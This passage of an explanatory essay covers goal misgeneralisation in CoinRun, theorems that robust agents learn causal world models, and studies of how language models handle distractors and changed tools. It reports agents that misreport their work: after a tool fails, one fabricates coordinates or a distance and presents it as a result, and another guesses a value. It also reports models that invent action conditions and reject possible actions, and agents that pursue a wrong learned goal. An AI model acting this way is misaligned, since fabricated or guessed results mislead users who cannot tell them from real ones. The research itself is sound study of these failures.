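3. The same feedback on a second telling message makes the odds 361 to 9, or 98%.

Since half the messages are informative, this takes about four messages on average. One piece of wrong feedback at the start would have raised the odds for the urgency rule from 9:1 to 171:1. The larger danger is that the agent cannot use feedback at all. If its training has ended and its policy does not adapt, it will misfile half the messages for as long as it runs.

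The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a version of this problem that no observation can settle in advance. He called an object "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue. Those emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first observed later will be blue.

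How simple a rule looks depends partly on the terms available for stating it, so "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. Suppose "bleen" describes objects that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time. Nothing observed before t can separate green from grue, whereas a single unmarked message from the manager could separate the two rules in the office example.

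Any learner that goes beyond its data must favour some generalisations over others, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. Dreyfus and Dreyfus continued the sequence 1, 2, 4 with either 8 or 7, and choosing between them requires such a bias. A bias is useful when it favours the patterns that people would choose. Children, for example, learn "green" rather than "grue" without anyone ruling out "grue".

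D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the engineering version of this problem, called underspecification. A deep network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well, so engineers may have to supply more information to single out the one they want. The network may instead learn a shortcut, a pattern such as the urgency mark that works in training but fails in more demanding conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning. They point to related findings in animal psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to natural and artificial learners.

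### The coin at the end of the level

A shortcut can change what an agent appears to be trying to do. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

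In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that training rewarded. In a failure of capability, the agent would instead get stuck or die. The distinction matters because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working.

The software-generated training levels already had many arrangements of obstacles, so the agent learned to handle new ones. Only the coin's position never changed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it in the tests. This is less surprising given the filing example, since 2% of 1,000 messages would be 20 informative cases, and two can be enough.

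Neural networks do not follow Bayes' formula that neatly, though. In a maze game, an agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's exact position.

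A new situation may have no obvious right answer. In another maze, an agent trained with a yellow line as its target had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so its choice depended on its own bias. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

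It is also hard to say exactly which goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, an agent that keeps running right ends up at the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to separate the two goals. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin. An agent's "goal" is therefore a summary of its behaviour and need not match anything stored inside it.

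The epistemic POMDP suggests that a more cautious agent, uncertain whether the coin or the end of the level earned the reward, would have taken the coin on its way to the end, usually with only a small detour. Training did not encourage this because the coin was always at the end of the level.

CoinRun is a simple game and its agents were small by later standards, but researchers have since repeated and extended the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced it and found that agents trained with coins spread over just the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that trained only with coins at the end and still generalised to coins elsewhere. It kept learning in the new levels without any reward information. Simply encountering a new situation can evidently help an agent correct a shortcut, if its design lets it use the experience.

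Changing what training optimises may help as well. Standard methods maximise the average reward, so rare situations count for little. If the coin lies away from the wall in one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores it loses at most about 0.1% of the average. Minimax regret training instead tries to limit the largest regret in any level, where regret is how much less a policy earns than the best policy would. In that one level, the agent's regret could be the whole reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves, in a formal version of the problem, that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average but not when it approximately achieves minimax regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard one, though they did not always find a policy that met the proof's minimax regret condition. The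 method also needs at least one training level where the two goals call for different behaviour.

Without such a level, the problem remains even for an agent that understands its environment perfectly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation but conflict sharply in some new one. Training may then yield a highly capable agent that has a correct model of the world but pursues the wrong goal in the new situation. The proof does not establish how often this happens. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict what it will do, using agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 new environments. According to this paper, comparatively little is known about how a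 sequence of training stages shapes the result.

### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that did well no matter how its environment changed could not be relying on coincidences. Richens and Everitt (2024) formalize this intuition as a theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model is a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It can predict the effects of an intervention, which a record of correlations cannot do.

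Hospital records might show, for example, that flu and fever go together. The records alone fit both the theory that flu causes fever and the reverse. But suppose a ward gives all its patients a drug that brings down fever. If flu causes fever, there will be as many cases of flu as before, but if fever causes flu, there will be fewer. A doctor who moves to that ward needs the right theory to make good diagnoses from the first day.

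Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks of a certain kind, an agent with low regret under a wide enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, in the sense that someone could work out the model from the agent's policy alone. The model covers all the variables that affect the outcome, including those the agent cannot observe. It is exact when the regret is zero, but when the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it and weak causal links may be missing.

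The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. As a simplified case, suppose 80% of patients have flu and a doctor has to guess whether a given patient has it. The ward then gives a perfect cure to a random fraction q of patients, and the doctor knows q but not who received the cure. The proportion with flu is now 0.8(1 − q). The best guess changes from "flu" to "no flu" when this proportion falls to one half, at q = 37.5%. An observer who didn't know the original figure could calculate it from the value of q at which the doctor's guess changed, since 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Richens and Everitt apply the same idea to many combinations of changes and recover the whole model.

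The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect the outcome. A diagnosis normally meets this condition. Making tea does not, because rattling crockery can wake the child next door.
- At least some changes in the environment would change the best decision.
- The agent does well under changes to every variable in the environment and under random mixtures of such changes. These include fixing a variable at one value or shifting it by a set amount.
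- The agent receives a description of what has changed.
- The variables and the agent's objective stay the same, and each variable has a finite number of values.

The fourth assumption strengthens the result, because an agent needs at least as much knowledge when nobody describes the change. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the first, which mainly simplifies the proofs. The third is very demanding, but they think an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal model. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for all these changes.

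Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents whose actions do change the environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a broken machine. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Anyone with access to the policy can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most:

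√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and an agent is at least half as likely to succeed as the best policy (δ = 0.5), the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.14 when the agent can pursue sequences of 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.014 when it can pursue sequences of 5,001. An agent that often fails must therefore still have learned a lot about its environment if it can handle long enough sequences. The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and records which one it pursues. The choice indicates which goal is more likely to succeed, and a series of these choices narrows down P.

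This theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of them and reach each one from any other, and that the rules do not change. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem may require more competence than necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that agents can only partly observe.

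Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in the same one. For example, a doctor who knows how often flu and fever will occur together tomorrow can plan for many goals without working out which causes which, but has to work it out when the ward changes its treatment.

### Whether agents can do without representation

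Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's idea that a robot can use the world itself as its model. They conclude that any agent that pursues a wide range of long-term goals well must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one.

The robot cricket has one task and nobody expects it to handle thousands of sequences of goals, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem also does not cover agents that aim only for the best immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best such agent's policy need not contain any information about how the environment works. This fits Wheeler's view that special-purpose mechanisms can act well within one context without representing it. But the theorem does limit how far anyone could extend Brooks's approach while still claiming that the robots have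 no model.

The theorems establish that an observer could calculate such a model from the agent's policy. They do not establish whether the model is a representation in the sense that Dreyfus and Wheeler disputed. Richens and colleagues state that the result does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Similarly, somebody could reconstruct a street map from an experienced taxi driver's routes even if the driver never consults a map, on paper or in the head. Dreyfus could therefore accept the theorems and still say that skilled action involves no representations.

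Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Li and colleagues of a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations represented the state of the board. When the researchers changed those activations, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network was using its representation of the board. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so it is one of the closed worlds that Dreyfus thought machines could handle.

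Both theorems start from an agent that already does well and derive what it must have learned, so they don't show that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data are compatible with several. The sorting agent has this problem, because its messages fit both the theory that the sender determines the right folder and the theory that the mark does. More messages of the same kind would not help. Its engineers would have to include messages in which the mark doesn't match the sender, perhaps by adding the mark at random, or build in an assumption that favours the sender.

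The theorems also concern environments whose variables or states are fixed in advance. Richens and Everitt note that their framework does not naturally describe some changes, such as the addition of new variables. A tea robot could have an excellent causal model of cups, kettles and cupboards, and low regret however they are rearranged, even if its model included nothing about water pipes. The theorems therefore apply more to the details of a known kind of situation than to Wheeler's inter-context problem, in which new kinds of situation can always arise.

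A good model also does not determine what the agent should try to achieve. Richens and Everitt take the objective as given, and an agent can use the same causal model to pursue any objective defined on its variables. An agent with a perfect model of CoinRun could use that model to collect the coin or to run past the coin to the wall.

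## How well language models pick out relevant information

Picking out relevant information is easiest when everything an agent needs is already in the context window. The model only has to use the right parts of the text and ignore the rest, without having to find out for itself that, say, a child is asleep next door. Researchers can test this by mixing relevant and irrelevant facts in a prompt, and models make mistakes even then.

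### The frame problem as a prompt

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) gave a written version of the frame problem to 13 models, counting a compressed copy of one of them separately. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in the square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and mimosa is in bloom in a park. A user wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts affect the trip and suggest a route. The prompt then adds construction on the way and a closed path near a café, and the user also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the model has to revise its plan.

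Each model answered five times. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60, with ten points for each of six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. None of the other nine models, all small and open, averaged more than 28.

These scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o was the only grader and graded its own answers as well as the other models', although it did not see the models' names. The prompt contains no map, so nobody could check whether a route was good. The compressed copy of Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 19 and the original scored 28, yet Oka describes the content of their answers as superficially identical and suggests that small differences in wording or tone may explain the gap.

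The main weakness, which a better grader would not fix, is that Oka had already done most of the selecting. Dennett's robot had to find the relevant facts among everything it knew, whereas the guide has only ten sentences, and the prompt indicates that some of them don't matter. The prompt also states that the path is closed, which a real guide would have to notice. The model also doesn't have to decide how long to think about the flashing windows of a distant building while the user waits. Oka acknowledges that the scenario does not fully simulate carrying out a real task. The high scores show that some models can write a sensible answer about relevance when asked, but not that they would act on what is relevant without being asked.

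### Keeping track of what actions change

Questions with definite answers make a stricter test. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, used puzzles that describe a starting state and a series of actions, then ask what is true at the end. This is close to the original frame problem in logic. Their method, ProRAC, makes a language model work through the actions one at a time:

1. The model extracts the starting state, the actions and the question from the text.
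2. For each action, the model receives the current state and a description in ordinary English of what every action requires and changes. It checks that the action is possible, then writes out the new state of every object.
3. The model compares the final state with the question.

If a truck drives from one depot to another, for instance, the model should change the truck's location and copy the entries for the crates unchanged. Wu and Liu compared this with simply asking the question, and with asking it after two worked examples. A selection of their results shows how much the benefit varied:

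| Task | Model | Question alone | Two worked examples | ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks: checking a plan | GPT-4o | 88.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Depots: tracking the state | GPT-4o | 73.7% | 78.9% | 94.7% |
| Mystery: effects of actions | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Grippers: effects of actions | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 79.0% | 59.6% |
| Visitall: tracking the state | GPT-4o | 80.0% | 86.7% | 53.3% |

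With ProRAC, all three models scored 100% on the block-stacking tasks, which involve at most five actions. The other four rows come from a benchmark with up to 19 actions. Wu and Liu corrected the errors they noticed in that benchmark's answer key, but others may remain, so small differences in those rows mean little. They suspect the method did badly on Visitall because Visitall's starting descriptions list every connection between locations, which makes it harder for the model to extract and update the state.

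Wu and Liu connect the models' mistakes with three classical problems. One is the frame problem, which they relate to cases where a model changed the state of an object that the action had not affected, or failed to update the state of one that it had.

The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects, which nobody has listed but which follow from how the world works. The spoon that moves with the tea-cup is an example. In the block puzzles, a model would move the top block of a pile to the table and correctly record that nothing was on top of it, but miss that the block underneath was now clear too.

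The qualification problem is that an action usually depends on more conditions than anyone could list. A tea robot can boil water if the kettle is full and switched on, unless there is a power cut, the heating element has burnt out, or somebody has cut the cable. In the puzzles, models sometimes failed to recognise that an action's conditions were met. They also invented conditions and rejected possible actions. GPT-4o-mini did this especially often.

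The mistakes resemble the classical problems but have a different cause. A logic program could not conclude that the moved object was still blue because it lacked an axiom, whereas the language models had a full description of what each action required and changed but failed to apply it consistently. Wu and Liu admit that their puzzles are toy worlds, but reasonably add that a model that is unreliable in them is even less likely to succeed in an open-ended world. They tested models from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

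### An irrelevant clause in a solvable problem

Another way to test whether a model can pick out relevant information is to add irrelevant information to a problem it can solve. Freda Shi and colleagues reported in 2023 that irrelevant context easily distracted language models. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered models' accuracy by up to 65%, and the researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

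One of the original school problems concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. Suppose somebody adds that five of the eggs she sells have brown shells. The answer is still $18, but a model that treats this detail as relevant could subtract the five and get (16 − 3 − 4 − 5) × 2 = $8.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced how such mistakes arise inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. They compared several versions of the same problems, letting the model write out its reasoning each time:

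- The original problems: 95.0% correct
- With a harmless clause containing no digits: 94.1%
- With a clause that required one more calculation: 91.2%
- With a harmless clause containing a number: 89.8%
- With a distracting clause containing the same number: 78.0%

Extra text alone made almost no difference. The model even did better when an added clause required more work than when the clause only seemed to. In 720 of its wrong answers, the model used the number from the distracting clause in its written reasoning.

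Qu and Gomes found that the model first strips away the story, then plans which operations to perform, then fills in the numbers and calculates. To find which step went wrong, they ran a distracting problem and replaced the model's activations for the question with those from the harmless version. When they did this in the first 22 of the model's 80 layers, the correct answer became as probable as in the harmless version. By layer 36, the replacement had almost no effect. The model therefore settled on the wrong answer between layers 22 and 36, where it plans its operations. In Janet's case, this would mean the model planned a subtraction the problem did not call for, rather than misreading a number or making an arithmetic error.

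Some attention heads in the planning layers pushed the model towards using the distracting clause, and others pushed against it. Qu and Gomes identified 134 that pushed against it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads from other layers. The network evidently contained a signal against using the clause, but it was too weak to prevent the errors. Doubling the heads that favoured the clause also corrected 33%, so the heads can't be cleanly separated into helpful and harmful ones. These results count against the idea that the model only matches surface patterns. It solves the problems in orderly stages, and the clause disrupts one of them.

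### Reasoning models and longer inputs

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, resist distraction better than standard models such as Llama-3.3-70B. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting sentences to mathematics problems in Bangla. One small standard model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points, but generated about five times as much text as standard models. The most damaging sentences gave quantities for something related to the subject of the problem, comparable to adding the number of ducks that Janet's neighbour keeps. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that two models adjusted their reasoning to fit an irrelevant detail that contained a single number.

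In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested larger reasoning models on 11 sets of tasks, including document search, competition mathematics and customer service. They added an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history or a "hard negative", a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the document, 62.5 with the chat history and 48.0 with the hard negative.

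The averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. An ordinary mean of the same results drops from 80.2 to 57.0 with hard negatives, a loss of 29% rather than 38%. That is still a large loss, but its size varied widely between tasks. Gemini's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84 to 33 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. A likely reason is that a mathematics problem already contains the relevant facts, while in a document search the model has to decide which passages count as evidence.

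Lee and colleagues found that with distractors present, accuracy declined as models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning did not necessarily cause the decline, because harder questions may also produce longer reasoning. They also found that giving the models tools such as a document search and a calculator improved results on clean inputs but worsened them on noisy ones, partly because the models accepted whatever the tools returned.

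Long inputs can cause errors even without distractors. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of statements about which items are in front of or behind others. GPT-5 was right at least 94% of the time on chains of up to 128 items, but only 76% of the time at 1,024. At that length, its answers to two equivalent versions of a problem agreed 67% of the time. This may be partly because attention has to separate the relevant tokens from more of the others as a text grows, but longer chains also take more steps to follow.

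Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, and their successors are considerably more capable. Experiments from October 2026 suggest that distance between an important observation and the decision that depends on it is now a minor problem by itself. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, placed up to 15 irrelevant steps between the two, and none of the competent systems they tested lost more than three percentage points. Irrelevant facts that suggested an action still hurt performance.

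### Reading correctly and acting wrongly

A model that chooses the wrong action may have missed a relevant fact, or it may have picked up the fact and failed to act on it. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems, most of them built to choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model. They asked each system to choose an action in 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings. They separately asked it factual questions about the same situations, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was holding.

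In the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. A high share is expected when a system usually answers them all correctly. GPT-6.1 did so in 94.3% of situations, so about 94% of its errors would have come in those situations even if reading did not affect its choices. The actual share was 85%. Reading correctly did help, since GPT-6.1 chose the right action 89.5% of the time when all its factual answers were right, compared with 70.1% otherwise.

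Li and colleagues calculated the consequences of the actions that were marked wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly. They found that 34% of these actions in one household simulator and 96% in a cooking game were as good as the listed answer. Many systems also shared real difficulties. All 14 competent fast systems read the same 141 situations correctly but still chose the wrong action, where chance would predict none. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of these situations.

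The factual questions might also have missed something that the decision required. To rule this out, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determined the answer. A tea robot's list might begin with "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and then "if the cup is dirty, wash it", and the robot has to apply the first rule whose condition holds. Four other facts were distractors. For example, an open cupboard door might suggest closing it, although no rule mentions doors.

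JEV, a fast commercial model, identified the four relevant facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given only a list of the facts, but in only 79.1% of cases when it had to work from the history of events. In 125 of its 251 errors, it applied a later rule when an earlier one also held. In 103 it responded to a distractor, and in 23 it chose the default action although a rule applied. Adding a summary of the relevant facts to the history raised its accuracy to 97.4%, while adding a summary of the distractors lowered it to 75.1%. Adding JEV's own answers to the factual questions raised its accuracy almost as much as the correct summary did, to 96.8%.

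JEV could identify the relevant facts and apply the rules separately, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Not every model had this problem. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly from the history 99.1% of the time, and GPT-6.1 did so 92.8% of the time, with most of its errors involving a misread fact. Clef, another fast model, struggled mainly with distractors, and removing them raised its accuracy by 33 points.

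A similar gap appeared in customer service. Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the changed record correctly, but they switched to the newly required action in only 22% to 57% of the 83 cases.

In a household simulator, the systems' errors often had causes other than missing facts. JEV chose correctly in 71.6% of 644 situations. Supplying the facts that a planner would need added 5.3 percentage points, while stating the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or putting it in place, added 16.3. In 37% of its original errors, JEV had identified both the facts and the sub-goal correctly when asked about them separately, so knowing them was not always enough. GPT-6.1 already chose correctly in 95.3% of these situations, and no added information improved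 that by more than 2.5 points. Each test covered a single decision and listed every permitted action, so GPT-6.1 never had to think of an action or deal with the results of its previous choice.

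## What happens when an agent's tools and rules change

In the single-decision tests that GPT-6.1 did well on, every permitted action worked as described. Outside a test, the actions change. A software company renames a function, a supplier starts quoting prices without tax, or somebody replaces the switch on the kettle. The task is the same and mostly the same facts matter, so this should be one of the easier kinds of novelty. The agent has to notice what is different and follow the new instructions, which are often already in its context window.

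### A controlled test of four kinds of change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who described the shifts that tool-using agents face as cascading, tested such changes in a setting they call OpenAgent. It covers four kinds:

- Query: the user asks for the same thing in other words, or buries the request in a long message
- Action: tools get new names, do something new under an old name, or depend on one another in a new order
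- Observation: a tool returns its result in a new format, or returns an error or nothing at all
- Domain: all of these change together, but the same sequence of steps still solves the problem

Live software can change or fail in the middle of an experiment, so the researchers built a sandbox from public data on places in Beijing. The sandbox holds each place's name, phone number, coordinates, district and category. The researchers replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that a model could not answer from memory. The agent has twelve tools, most of which look up one item from another. One finds coordinates from a name, another finds a phone number from coordinates, and a third finds a name from a phone number. Answering a question takes up to six steps. To locate a place from its phone number, for example, the agent must first look up its name.

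Lv and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They trained one to imitate correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a right answer and 20% for the right format. With the tools unchanged, the imitation agent answered 82.3% of 880 new questions correctly, compared with 91.4% for the reinforcement-learning agent and 29.3% for the original model.

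### From a renamed tool to a wrong answer

One of their transcripts shows how an extra word in a tool's name can lead to an error:

1. A user asks for the distance between a point, whose coordinates the user supplies, and a place called kkiybhpg. The agent first needs the coordinates of kkiybhpg.
2. In training, the tool for this was `search_map_coordinates`. The agent's instructions now list it as `search_for_map_coordinates`, and it works as before.
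3. The imitation agent calls `search_map_coordinates`.
4. The sandbox returns an error, because no tool has that name any more.
5. The agent writes that the search has failed. It then calls the distance tool anyway, with coordinates for kkiybhpg that no tool has returned.

The last step is the most harmful because the distance tool works on any two points, so it would return a plausible number that the user could not tell from a correct one. The agent could have avoided this by reading the list of tools. But the list never changed during training, so the agent could do well by memorising the names. This is another case of underspecification. On a different question, the reinforcement-learning agent used the new name at the first attempt.

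This transcript is not typical, since the extra word in this tool's name lowered the imitation agent's overall accuracy by less than one point. Putting a "1" in the name of the tool for adult ticket prices lowered it by 15 points. The table gives accuracy at the end of training for a selection of the tests:

| Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Request buried in a long message | 75.2% | 61.0% |
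| "1" added to the price tool's name | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| Random code as the price tool's name | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Price tool's old name now does another job | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| Price tool fails, but another would work | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Price tool fails and the error names a replacement | 48.9% | 88.5% |
| Lookup tools work in the opposite direction | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Medical facilities instead of general places | 59.2% | 87.8% |

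Some changes did no harm. Both agents coped with results in a new format and with a new keyword in the format for calling tools.

Both agents did much worse with the misleading name than with the random one. In the misleading-name test, the old tool's description ruled out its former use, and the list included a new tool that did the old job, but the agents often still called the old tool. In another test, the adult price tool returned a tenth of the full price instead of half. The imitation agent noted the new rule correctly, then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 was 94. The correct answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2 would have given 94, and that was the training rule for child tickets, which were a fifth of the full price. Like the fast systems that read a situation correctly but chose the wrong action, the agent had the relevant fact but failed to use it.

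Lv and colleagues emphasise that reinforcement learning produced the more robust agent, and it did in most tests. But when the request came in a long message, the reinforcement learning agent lost 30 points, while the imitation agent lost seven. This exception matters in practice because users write long messages more often than developers give their tools random names.

Neither agent could handle tools that worked in reverse. For example, one tool in training found a name from a phone number, and its replacement in the test found a phone number from a name. The documentation stated the new order, but the agents often planned as if the tools still worked the old way. Training improved the imitation agent's performance on the original task but reduced it on this variant. Halfway through training, it got 13.4% of the reversed-tool questions right, compared with 20.2% for the original model.

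Lv and colleagues also report that robustness declines as training continues, but their detailed results only partly support this. With reversed tools, the reinforcement-learning agent kept 69% of its normal accuracy after 40 training steps and 48% after 280. But with the misleading name, the imitation agent's accuracy rose from 21.1% after 200 steps to 40.8% after 800.

Sometimes an agent should give up. When the distance tool failed and nothing could replace it, the imitation agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres, as though the tool had worked. In one case, the reinforcement-learning agent acknowledged the failure but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues suggest that its rewards encouraged guessing. Every training question had an answer, so the agent could earn a reward only by giving one, even if it had to guess.

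To check whether the sandbox caused these patterns, they replaced its distance tool with a commercial driving-distance service and retrained both agents, and the same patterns appeared.

### Adding disturbances to the training data

The imitation agent learned only from examples in which every tool worked, whereas the other agent ran into errors as it practised. Its advantage might therefore come from having experienced failure rather than from learning by reward. Lv and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. In what they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, the agent still learns by imitation, but they disturb 30% of the examples in one of three ways:

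- A tool returns something unexpected in the middle of a solution, and the example continues with a suitable correction
- A tool fails with no alternative, and the example ends with a refusal
- Tools have new names and reworded descriptions

At the end of training, the ordinary imitation agent lost 50.4% of its normal accuracy when given the misleading name, while the new agent lost 4.1%. The share of impossible questions that the agent refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The reported loss from reversed tools fell from 28.0% to 9.8%, but the paper's detailed results give the first figure as 52%, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

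Each kind of example mainly helped with the problem it resembled. Examples of refusal alone brought refusals to 99.2%, but the misleading name still reduced that agent's accuracy by 38.9%. Examples with renamed tools alone left refusals at 2.1% but reduced the loss from reversed tools to 10.6%, so some of what the agent learned carried over to a rather different change.

The method depends on somebody thinking of cases that separate the right rule from the shortcut, as does placing the coin at random in a few of CoinRun's training levels. Lv and colleagues generated the disturbances without using the specific variations in the test, but both the disturbances and the test included renamed tools, redirections and fatal errors. The test was therefore much less new to the developers than to the agent, and it does not show how the agent would respond to a kind of change nobody had anticipated.

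Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its calls as it makes them. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, with renamed fields, outdated examples and unnecessary tools. Software that repaired the model's calls fixed failures without retraining. This worked because a program could detect most faulty calls by checking them against the current list of tools and fields.

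### Changes that raise no error

A program cannot detect a change that way if every call still succeeds. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loud changes, such as a removed function that causes an error, from quiet ones. One update to the programming language Python, for example, made its function for adding up numbers slightly more accurate. Code that uses the function still runs, but its results may no longer match the totals in a company's ledger. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents noticed plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

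Chen and colleagues collected 73 tasks based on documented changes to three widely used programs, Python, Node.js and SQLite. The SQLite version dates from October 2026, probably after the models' training had ended. In the main experiments, a model repaired each procedure by choosing among ready-made pieces of code. The researchers then calculated what share of all possible wrong repairs would pass a check before release. When the check used typical inputs, 41% passed. Adding one unusual input, chosen with the release note in mind, reduced this to 6.5%. Typical inputs rarely trigger the behaviour that has changed, so whoever writes the check has to know what is relevant about the change.

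Few of the wrong repairs by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model from 2026, passed any of the checks. When the models wrote whole programs instead, GPT-5.6-luna again made few mistakes, but they were hard to catch. Of its wrong programs that ran without errors, 71% passed the check on typical inputs and 48% still passed when the unusual input was added. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, adding the unusual input reduced the share that passed from 52% to 11%. The sample of GPT-5.6-luna's mistakes was small, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, better models will make fewer errors, but those errors will be harder to find.

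These models were repairing code, so they had reason to look for a change. That made their job easier than that of an agent in the middle of a task, which may have no such hint.

### Hidden rules and unreliable observations

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested larger models in a game where the rules were partly hidden and kept changing. The player moves around a square grid, collects three pieces of a key and leaves through a door. Four difficulties apply at once:

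- The player normally sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it and has to discover what some tiles do. A "rule tile" may produce a piece of the key if the player has plenty of energy, or a hazard if energy is low and another hazard is next to it.
- The environment changes every 25 steps, which can make moves less reliable or more costly. Every 50 steps the player jumps to another place, and hazards can spread at any time.
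- Up to 20% of the visible cells may appear wrongly, and up to 10% of moves fail at random.
- Every 100 steps the player's own abilities drift, so that looking further ahead may cost more energy than before.

The models, all from 2025, played 50 games on each size of grid. Their success rates were:

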